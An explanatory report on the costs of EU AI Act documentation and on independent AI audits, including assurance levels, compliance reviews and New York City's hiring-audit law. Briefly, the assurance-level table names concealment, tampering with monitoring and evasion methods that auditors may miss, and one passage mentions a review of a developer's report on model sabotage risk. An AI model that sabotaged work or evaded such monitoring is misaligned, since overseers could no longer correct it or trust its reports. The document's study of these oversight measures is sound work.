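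Documentation can still change what a reader notices. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked on it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which they used, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and its participants had one short document about the task in front of them, so the result may not apply to someone who has to find the relevant page in a long file.

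Reading 200 pages at two minutes a page takes six hours and 40 minutes, in which a loan officer could review 40 applications at ten minutes each. Nobody can read the whole file for every refusal, but an officer could read it once, which would add less than three seconds per case over 10,000 cases a year. The officer would then have to remember one line about parental leave from somewhere in the middle, perhaps months later.

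National Law Review's *The Explainability Illusion* (2025) goes further and argues that elaborate compliance documents satisfy the law while hiding gaps in human oversight. It claims that many operators admit to not understanding how their systems reach conclusions, but it is an opinion piece and gives no data for this. Such a gap could arise without anyone trying to hide it. Everyone on the route from the test report to the screen could do what the law requires, and the officer would still not know about parental leave.

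### The estimate behind the AI Act

The most detailed cost figures predate the law. They come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, used the German statistical office's standard tables to assign hours to them, and checked the results with experts and companies. The estimates are for an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop.

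| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 per cent of the development cost. Documents and information for users account for €8,017 of that total, or a little over a quarter. Most of the money goes into making the system accurate and supervising it, so cutting the paperwork alone could save only a limited amount.

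The provider must also turn its internal records into a technical file that someone else can examine. Renda and colleagues allowed 150 hours for this at €32 an hour, or €4,800 in total. They took the 150 hours from an earlier Commission evaluation of product rules, where it was the time needed to write the file for a laptop. They divided the hours equally among the five requirements, 30 for each.

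A laptop is a weak basis for comparison because its specifications stay the same after it leaves the factory, whereas a developer may retrain a credit model several times a year and has to describe data about thousands of people. Most experts at a workshop also considered €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. At €80 an hour, the same file would cost €12,000. A medical device expert told the researchers that a small or mid-sized company might spend between €10,000 and €30,000 on a file, though that range included internal testing, which the study had counted elsewhere.

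The estimate also covers writing the file but not the time a customer's staff need to read it. If a bank asked 100 loan officers to read 200 pages each, at the same €32 an hour, it would spend about €21,300, more than four times the estimated cost of writing the technical file. But a developer pays for the documents once and can supply them to many customers. If 50 banks bought the model, the full €29,277 would come to less than €600 per bank.

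### How €29,277 became €31 billion

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) attracted attention in July 2021 with a much larger estimate. Mueller predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that argued against the proposed law.

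He had taken his figures from the study by Renda and colleagues. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected to how he had used them. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) points out that he applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI. The main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of the total. CEPS adds that the full 17 per cent applies only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

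For high-risk systems alone, the study's yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion, or 3 to 8 per cent of Mueller's total. The study's assumption that the 17 per cent cost applies to only a tenth of all spending also makes Mueller's forecast about investment hard to explain, because it raises spending by an average of just 1.7 per cent.

CEPS was defending its own work, but this objection follows from the text of the law. The 10 per cent figure is less certain, because the Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. At 15 per cent, the study's upper total would rise to about €3.6 billion. In at least 74 of the 408 position papers sent to the Commission, organisations called its idea of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement, so companies could not be sure what they would have to pay for.

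Mueller's other headline figure, from his press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, is that a typical small or mid-sized company that deploys a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS suspects that he added the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) to its figure for maintaining one each year (€71,400). Such a system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

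Those numbers are one Philips specialist's estimates for a medical device company with 100 employees. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered them the most realistic. Tech Monitor reports that Mueller's paper applied the €400,000 to businesses with up to 50 employees. More importantly, providers are the ones required to have such a system. A small lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer and would not have to set one up, so the press release names the wrong kind of company.

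Both sides mostly argued about totals for the whole economy, which are of little use to a company planning its budget. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* therefore examines the costs to individual providers and deployers, and leaves the wider economy for later. It also criticises the Commission's analysis and comments on Mueller's. Separating providers from deployers matters particularly for documentation, because the provider pays to write it and the deployer pays to read it and put it into practice.

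### Work that a careful developer would do anyway

Renda and colleagues expected costs in 2025 to be roughly €18,700 per product, about 36 per cent lower than their first estimate. They expected this because companies would get faster with practice and already did some of the work. For example, a developer that wants to sell an accurate model has to test it, whether or not a law requires this.

A Commission spokesperson made the same point against Mueller, telling Tech Monitor that companies ensured accuracy and robustness anyway in order to sell their products. Mueller replied that, if so, this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission answered that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill.

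Mueller's reply assumes that companies are all alike. A careful developer has little to add and pays little, but one that never compared error rates between groups has to start doing so and pays more. The law mainly affects the second developer, where both the new cost and the new protection arise. An average reduction of 36 per cent does not show this difference.

A quality management system also has to be maintained every year. On the study's figures, it would cost between €550,000 and €687,000 over five years, and at the lower estimate more than half of that would be maintenance. A company with ten AI products could spread the cost across them, at €55,000 to €69,000 each, but a company with one product would have to recover all of it from that product. For this reason, some people at the study's workshop suggested shared platforms for small companies.

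The provider also has to keep the technical file up to date. If updates took 50 hours a year, they would take 250 hours over five years, compared with 150 for the original file. Renda and colleagues list the distinction between one-off and recurring costs as a limitation of their estimates. They also left out the cost of external legal advice, which varies greatly between companies and could easily exceed the €4,800 for the file.

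### The Canadian figures

Etemad's 2026 preprint reports more recent figures, apparently from practice, for 15 Canadian organisations, five of them federal, five provincial and five private companies that work in several provinces. According to the preprint, organisations that assess a system separately for each jurisdiction need 192 to 256 person-hours per system. They produce three to five sets of documents, which total 150 to 300 pages and overlap by 60 to 70 per cent. Keeping everything current takes another 40 to 60 hours a year.

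Etemad seems to have calculated the hours rather than measured them. Etemad multiplies three to four weeks per jurisdiction by an average of four jurisdictions to get 12 to 16 weeks. At 16 hours, or two working days, a week, that is exactly the 192 and 256 hours reported. Time sheets from 15 different organisations would be unlikely to match so exactly.

The average of four jurisdictions is also puzzling. According to Etemad's own comparison, the federal directive applies to federal institutions, Ontario's law to its public sector and Quebec's to private companies. Ten of the 15 organisations are federal departments or provincial agencies, which would therefore seldom have to satisfy four sets of rules.

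Etemad's account of his methods describes how he analysed laws, consulted experts and invented scenarios, but it mentions no survey, interviews or records from the 15 organisations. He also discloses that he removed several "hypothetical sources" used in earlier drafts. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested his framework in a real organisation. The claim that it shortens an assessment to between six and eight weeks rests on his invented scenarios. His company, Scitus Solutions, has the same name as the framework and may profit if others adopt it.

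One of his totals also seems to mix one-off and recurring costs. He estimates that organisations without enough in-house expertise spend $45,000 to $75,000 per system on outside advice, and that those with ten or more systems pay over $500,000 a year. Ten systems at that rate would cost $450,000 to $750,000, but this is a yearly cost only if the organisation assesses every system from scratch each year. By his own estimate, maintenance would take 400 to 600 hours for all ten.

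The claim about overlap deserves more confidence, apart from the exact percentage. Etemad extracted 127 requirements from published laws and policies and found 23 that several jurisdictions share and only two possible conflicts. Anyone can check this against the texts. It makes sense that an organisation would describe the same system and tests several times for different authorities.

### What the Omnibus saves

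The Digital Omnibus on AI is supposed to reduce such costs in Europe. The AI Act already allowed small companies to submit technical documentation in a simpler form. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it wanted to extend this and other relief to somewhat larger companies. In its press release, the Commission estimated the saving at €225 million a year or more. Its estimate of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029 covered a package of digital laws, including rules on data and cybersecurity.

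The €225 million is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study. At €4,800 each, it would pay for nearly 47,000 technical files a year. It also equals between 31 and 65 per cent of the study's forecast for what all companies in the EU would spend on all five requirements in 2025. Relief from only some duties for one group of companies should save a smaller share. The Commission may now expect many more high-risk systems, or it may have counted costs that Renda and colleagues left out. Until the reason for the difference is known, the two figures together are not a reliable guide to how much of the burden the Omnibus removes.

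Postponing the duties saves providers less money than it seems to. A provider of a credit-scoring model that waits from August 2026 to December 2027 avoids 16 months of maintaining its quality management system, which would cost about €95,000 on the study's figures. It still has to pay to set the system up later. Providers that had already prepared for August 2026 recover little of what they spent. During those 16 months, an authority that wants to examine a credit model may not find the file that the AI Act will require.

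### Documents that nobody reads every day

Technical documentation is worth keeping even if it is rarely read, because it is useful after something goes wrong. If a court in 2031 examines applications that a bank refused in 2029, the developers may have left and the model may no longer run. The documentation can still show which version of the model the bank used, what data it was trained on and what the developers knew about its errors.

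Such a record has to be linked to the individual decision, which is difficult if, as Piernot observed, a company's logs omit the model version. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, while the technical documentation must be kept for ten years. Financial law may require banks to keep logs for longer. Where it does not, an applicant who complains after a year could find a complete description of the model but no record of what it did with her file.

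Documentation can also show who was at fault. The bank is more to blame if it ignored the 15 per cent error rate that the developer reported, and the developer is more to blame if it found the problem and kept it out of the instructions. Stewart's legal cases suggest that such evidence helps people challenge a decision, although the cases probably overstate how much it helps.

The developer may benefit just from writing the file. A form with a field for accuracy by group stays incomplete until someone runs the test. If the result is bad, improving the model costs less before the sale than after a complaint. This works only if people take the question seriously, and the practitioners in Heger's study often didn't see why it was there. A company that expects its records to appear in court may also prefer not to measure something it would then have to write down. Annex IV reduces this temptation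 by making the omission itself a breach of the law.

There is little direct evidence that companies with better documentation build safer systems. Comparing companies would be difficult, because one that documents its work well is probably careful in other ways too.

### Shorter layers and shared templates

The technical file can stay long if other people receive shorter versions. In the bank's case, the compliance staff could get two pages listing the model's known weaknesses, the model version they apply to and references to the supporting tests. The loan officer would see a one-line note, only on the applications it concerns. For an applicant with a gap in her employment record, the note might be a reminder to check for parental leave.

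An experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues (2023) supports giving this kind of information to the person who decides. In three tasks, including spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, they showed 225 participants descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions could improve accuracy, partly because people recognised more of the AI's failures and partly because they relied on it more where it was good. The researchers knew the AI's weaknesses and could describe them precisely, whereas a bank would depend on its supplier to have found them.

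Each shorter version also leaves something out, and whoever writes it decides what. A supplier has little reason to put its model's worst result in the two-page summary. The bank could have its own staff compare the summary with the full test results, if the contract gives them access. It could also test the line on the screen on old files with known errors.

*The Explainability Illusion* similarly recommends telling people how developers built and validated a system, under which conditions it works and when its output is uncertain, instead of explaining each decision. That would suit compliance staff, who look at the system as a whole, but an officer still needs to know how to handle each case.

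Shared templates would reduce the repetition that Etemad describes. Suppose an organisation writes a 60-page set of documents for each of four authorities, and 39 pages of every set contain the same material. It could write those 39 pages once and add 21 for each authority, which would cut the total from 240 pages to 123. Updates would also be safer, because a corrected error rate would go into one place instead of four. However, the authorities would have to agree to accept the common part, and a mistake in it would reach all of them.

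Most of these documents describe the AI system. The template that Gaube and colleagues propose for developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers also describes the people who supervise the system. It covers the system's known limitations and the signals that will alert overseers to a problem. It also covers how often overseers check, what authority they have, when they must act and how they record their reasons. It has separate entries for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

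If the bank filled this in for its credit model, it would list the higher error rate for people returning from parental leave as a known limitation. It would then have to name the signal that alerts the loan officer, and would find that there was none. A conventional technical file might never reveal that the signal is missing, because it can describe the weakness correctly without covering what the officer sees on screen.

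Gaube and colleagues found that completing the template with concrete answers required people who work with the system every day as well as experts in the technology and in AI governance. If three people spent two days each on it, the bank would use about 45 working hours, nearly a third of what Renda and colleagues allowed for a whole technical file. The bank could limit the hours by starting with the weaknesses most likely to harm applicants and leaving the rest for later.

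## What independent auditors need, find and cost

The supplier of the bank's credit model may report that the model wrongly refuses 15 per cent of good borrowers who recently returned from parental leave. The bank has to take the supplier's word for this figure, and the applicant has to take the bank's. An outsider could repeat the test, but would need access to the model, suitable data and enough independence to report a bad result.

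### Four kinds of examination

People use the word "audit" for examinations that differ in who chooses the examiner and what the examiner can demand.

| Examination | Examiner | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own staff | The company | Outsiders rarely see the results |
| Commissioned review | An outside firm the company hires | The company | The company negotiates scope and access |
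| Assessment by a notified body | An organisation that an EU member state has designated | The provider | Few kinds of AI system need one |
| Inspection | A regulator | The public | Regulators have limited staff and expertise |

An internal audit can find faults before a product goes on sale. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that companies rarely share the results and that outsiders don't consider such audits independent. An external audit addresses the lack of independence, but it may come too late to prevent harm if it starts only after release.

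Notified bodies are the officially designated examiners under the AI Act. Under Article 43, providers of hiring, education and credit-scoring systems assess those systems themselves, without a notified body, so a CE mark on a credit model doesn't mean that an outsider has tested it. Verma and colleagues overstate the law's requirements when they describe notified bodies as evaluating systems for hiring and education, among others. A provider of biometric software may need a notified body, depending largely on whether it has followed the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for that product.

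### An audit of the credit model

Suppose the bank hires an outside firm to check whether its model refuses good borrowers more often in some groups than others. The bank and the firm first agree on the scope, which is the model version now in use, with the bank's own settings. An audit with a narrow scope can miss problems elsewhere. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not get access to the company's other tools.

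The auditors then need the model, past applications with their outcomes, and interviews with staff. The bank may be unable to provide all of this because its supplier owns the model. Davis and colleagues discuss an audit in which the drug company AstraZeneca had a similar difficulty. Outside partners had supplied data and models, which limited what the auditors could examine.

In the bank's case, the auditors repeat the supplier's test and get the same 15 per cent. But the supplier assumed that the bank would refuse anyone with a default risk above 9 per cent, and the bank's limit is 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, the model refuses 44 of the 200 returning parents who repaid their loans, or 22 per cent.

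Auditors can run this test only if they can identify the returning parents. Auditors often lack such information, especially about ethnic origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) deals with this problem at DUO, the Dutch education agency, which used an algorithm to give students risk scores. The audit used software that groups people with similar characteristics and looks for groups with unusual results, without data on anyone's origin. An unusual result is a reason to investigate a group but does not prove discrimination.

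The auditors next send the bank their draft findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting a company correct factual errors and add evidence at this stage, while recording its objections so that it cannot quietly negotiate a better conclusion. The auditors should correct their figure if the bank shows that two of the 44 borrowers had defaulted, but they should keep the comparison with other borrowers if the bank merely dislikes it.

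The supplier then corrects the records that list parental leave as unemployment and retrains the model. The auditors repeat the test, and the model now refuses 18 of the 200, or 9 per cent. They have to repeat their other tests too, because the retrained model may make new mistakes.

The bank's board and its regulator get the full report, and the public gets a shorter version without trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues want even the public version to state the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence it justifies. If the bank announces only that an audit took place, the applicant won't learn that the model had a problem with parental leave.

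### Why documents give weak assurance

The outside firm found the 22 per cent by running the model. Someone who read only the supplier's file would have seen 15 per cent and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Brundage and colleagues write about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They argue that publishing more documents cannot by itself establish whether its developers manage risks well, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret, and because companies write the documents about themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about self-certification. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

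Even an honest and accurate document can mislead if readers draw conclusions about more than it covers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may examine a developer's best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The developer may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Parts that are each safe may be unsafe when combined. The files that contain the model may be easy for thieves to reach even if the public product is secure.

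Most outside evaluators can't rule out such errors. According to the same paper, by December 2025 most could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary user would. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers frequently changed their systems without giving evaluators a chance to reassess them.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from limited to very high.

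| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more; some access to the model's internals, logs, safety records and staff | Negligence; test results the company chose because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
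| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

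The first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. A favourable AAL-1 report is therefore useful to a customer worried about carelessness, but much less useful to a government that suspects a developer of hiding a model. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

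METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, examining the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In a related analysis, METR saw an unredacted safety document, so it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable, which an ordinary reader can't judge.

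Deeper access requires protection for the company's secrets. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and a small team can see the most sensitive material without passing it on. Software can also let auditors run tests without seeing the model's inner workings or revealing their questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

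The four levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which could gain business if companies followed its advice. Still, naming the level in an audit report would help even a sceptical reader by showing what the auditors did not rule out.

### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

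In a compliance review, a narrower kind of audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that says how it will handle severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from judging whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises very little in its framework could pass a compliance review easily.

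The paper sets out six decisions a company has to make about such a review and describes a minimal and a comprehensive approach to each.

| Decision | Minimal | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the "Big Four" accounting firms | A Big Four firm together with subject experts |
| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical tests |
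| Method | Judge the promises as written | Turn each promise into detailed checks |
| Publication | Say that a review took place | Publish a summary and share details with key outsiders |
| If the company falls short | Delay nothing | Delay certain development or release steps until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Choosing a reviewer is difficult because few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly for experience with compliance and confidential information, but low for knowledge of AI. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly for knowledge of AI, but low for compliance experience. A joint team could combine their strengths, but it would cost more to set up and could leave it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

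Detailed checks make vague promises easier to test. A company might promise to keep updating its argument for a model's safety after release. A reviewer could check whether two employees have that task and whether they meet after every update. But the company could pass both checks even if those employees approve a wrong argument, so someone still has to examine the argument itself.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, because studies in other fields found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Reviews could also alert a board to problems that staff had not reported, and reassure competitors that a company is not cutting corners. These benefits are plausible, but the paper has no data from AI companies that had such a review.

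Reviews also create security risks, since a reviewer may learn where a company's defences are weak. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure doesn't show how many of these incidents reviewers caused, or how many others they prevented by finding weaknesses first. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and limiting each reviewer to part of the material.

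Employees may also hold back information because they fear retaliation or believe that speaking up will change nothing. Anonymous interviews can help, but in a team of four, a manager may easily guess who talked. A reviewer who relies on interviews alone could miss problems that staff know about and give the company a favourable report.

### Published audits without an outside auditor

Davis and colleagues searched academic databases for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They selected 58 of 4,259 documents. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and in 46.6 per cent the audited system's developers had a role in the audit.

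The paper also states that nearly 75 per cent of the audits used an internal approach. It does not explain how the audits were counted, and the figure is close to the 74.1 per cent of documents that did not involve outside vendors. An audit without outside vendors can still have an outside auditor, so the exact percentage is doubtful. It is more plausible that most of the audits were internal, because outsiders often can't get the data and models that an audit requires.

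About two thirds of the 58 documents, which came from a search in November 2024, proposed or described a method rather than applying an existing one. Confidential reviews would not appear in academic databases, so the documents are not a sample of audits that companies have paid for. They do show that researchers use the word "audit" loosely. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, so two systems that had each passed an "audit" might have passed completely different tests.

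### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires an independent audit of software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and has applied it since July 2023. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation.

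The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. American regulators have long used a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, so this tool passes this test.

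The result can change if some applicants did not state their sex. Suppose there were another 100 such applicants, 40 men and 60 women, and the tool recommended 20 of the men and five of the women. The true rates would then be 33.3 per cent for men and 21.2 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.63. An auditor who left these 100 people out would have approved a tool that fails the test.

The law also leaves many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect, how they interpret it, or whether the audit covers only the software or also the people who use it. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of the organisation's governance and risk assessment to the required calculation.

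*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law doesn't require any action when an audit finds a disparity, so an employer that publishes a bad ratio can keep using the tool. Publication was supposed to put pressure on employers, but few published anything, and the same paper reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), which seems to cover a later stage of the same research, gives 18 audit reports and 13 notices from 391 employers. In both counts, about 5 per cent of employers had posted an audit.

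This does not mean that 95 per cent broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool helps enough with the decision for the law to cover it, and a company that uses no such tool has nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. Requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool would help outsiders tell the difference.

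The published audits probably also give too favourable a picture. Most of them showed tools passing the 0.8 test, although other research mentioned by Consumer Reports suggested that many hiring tools fail it. The researchers suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, because a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue. iTutorGroup's $365,000 settlement was 730 times the fine for a first violation of the city's law. Fines for later violations are higher, but a lawyer could still reasonably advise a client that withholding a bad audit is safer than publishing it.

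Enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations. The auditors made 13 recommendations.

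DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The 17 violations are only potential ones, and one company could account for several. But the comptroller's office and the department reviewed the same companies and reached very different results, so the department's low count was poor evidence that employers were complying. The city has promised improvements.

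### What developers must do and have promised

Newer audit duties fall mainly on the companies that build AI. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo annual audits from 2028. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual independent audits of large online platforms and search engines. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice, which commits them to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

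The scope of such an audit depends on the rules it checks against. Brundage and colleagues compared which risks several laws cover and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor who checks only compliance with these laws could therefore approve a product that harms some users in that way.

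Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These embedded evaluators could see decisions as the company makes them, instead of reconstructing them months later. But they would rely on the company for daily access, so their independence would depend largely on whether they may publish criticism without its permission.

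On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. New York's experience suggests that this lack of legal force matters, since most employers there published nothing even though they could be fined.

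### Fees, staff time and small companies

The cost of an AI audit is hard to find out. Auditors and developers usually sign confidential contracts, and none of the works discussed here gives a fee that someone paid. Brundage and colleagues call their figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Homewood and colleagues list the kinds of cost but give no amounts. Eticas, a company that sells software for New York's bias audits, claims in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that it charges a fraction of the price of manual audits, but gives neither price.

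Durations are slightly better known. An AAL-1 audit should take from a few weeks to a few months, and METR's incident review at OpenAI took three people six days, or about 144 working hours on site. That figure excludes the time of the company's employees, who have to find documents, answer questions and supervise access. If ten employees each spent two weeks on a review, that would add 800 hours.

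Homewood and colleagues point out that some of these costs do not depend on the size of the review, so they are hardest on small companies. Comparing an assumed price of $200,000 for a review with the estimates for the first two assurance levels shows this effect.

| Cost of the review | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $2 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (assumed) | 0.04% | 10% |
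| $300,000–600,000 (AAL-1) | 0.06–0.12% | 15–30% |
| $1 million (lowest AAL-2 estimate) | 0.2% | 50% |

Few companies with $2 million in revenue could pay for even the cheapest of these reviews every year. A revenue threshold such as the one in Illinois exempts them and is easy to apply because companies already report their revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with $490 million in revenue could have a more dangerous model than one with $600 million, and a new company could release a powerful model before it has many customers.

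A threshold based on a model's abilities would track the risk more closely, but would be harder to predict and administer. Brundage and colleagues also discuss thresholds based on computing power, but warn that these become outdated when developers find other ways to improve their models. A low threshold of any kind could create more demand than good auditors can meet, which would encourage quick, superficial work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time.

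Companies can lower the cost by sharing evidence. If 50 banks use the same credit model and each commissions a $200,000 review, they spend $10 million in total. If the supplier instead commissions one $200,000 review and gives every bank the results, and each bank spends $10,000 testing its own settings and customers, the total is $700,000. The separate tests are necessary because, as in the example above, a figure that is right for the supplier can be wrong for the bank. However, a mistake in the shared review would affect all 50 banks.

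Public funding is another possibility. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can build a capable testing body, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the industry. They prefer private auditors supervised by a public body, as in financial auditing. This would save public money but leaves open who would pay the auditors.

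### When the audited company pays

An auditor whose fee depends on a favourable result has a conflict of interest. A fixed fee removes only part of that conflict, because the auditor may still want the company's business next year. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors depending on a few large clients.

Other industries therefore treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An AI auditor that earns $1 million from one developer would need total fees of at least $10 million to stay within the 10 per cent limit, or about $6.7 million to stay within the 15 per cent limit. That is difficult in a market with so few developers, and the paper accepts that frontier AI may need a higher limit. It also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that people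 wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

Homewood and colleagues observe, however, that companies tend to hire reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be strict. This incentive is strongest when outsiders eventually learn that an audit was wrong. If reports stay confidential and failures are rare, a lenient auditor can keep a good reputation for years.

Auditing would be safer if the company being audited did not pay the auditor directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also pay auditors from a fee charged to all developers. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion paid 0.05 per cent, the fund would have $50 million a year, enough for 50 audits at $1 million each. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

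Auditors paid by someone other than the developer would still not be fully independent, because developers currently decide whether to give outsiders access. A critical auditor might not be invited back, even if a charity had paid for the work. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Auditors could also report a refusal of access as a negative finding, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence without good reason.

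### What changes for the loan officer

An audit can reduce the number of errors the bank's loan officers have to catch. Suppose 1,000 applicants a year have recently returned from parental leave and would repay their loans. The model refuses 220 of them, and the officers overturn 30 per cent of those refusals, so 154 good borrowers go without a loan. If better information on the screen led the officers to overturn 50 per cent, 110 would still go without. If the audit instead led the supplier to cut the refusals to 90, and the officers still overturned 30 per cent, 63 would go without.

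The benefit of the audit depends on what the bank changes in response. If the bank only asks officers to record how they reviewed each refusal, their work may get worse. A two-minute form would take up about a quarter of the officer's time for each file, and the model would still make the same mistakes. The next auditor would find a complete set of forms and might conclude that oversight had improved.

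Auditors could test the officers' working conditions as well as the model by putting old files with known errors into the normal queue. If the officers corrected only 30 of 100 files, the bank would have a reason to look at their time, training and authority, which it would not get from a check that an oversight procedure exists. Such tests seem to be rare. Only 6.9 per cent of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed assessed oversight, by which they mean whether it is clear who has the authority to make and change decisions.

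Loan officers will always have to catch some errors themselves. An audit of 10,000 past loans can show that a model treats returning parents badly, but not that one applicant's file lists a debt she has already paid off.
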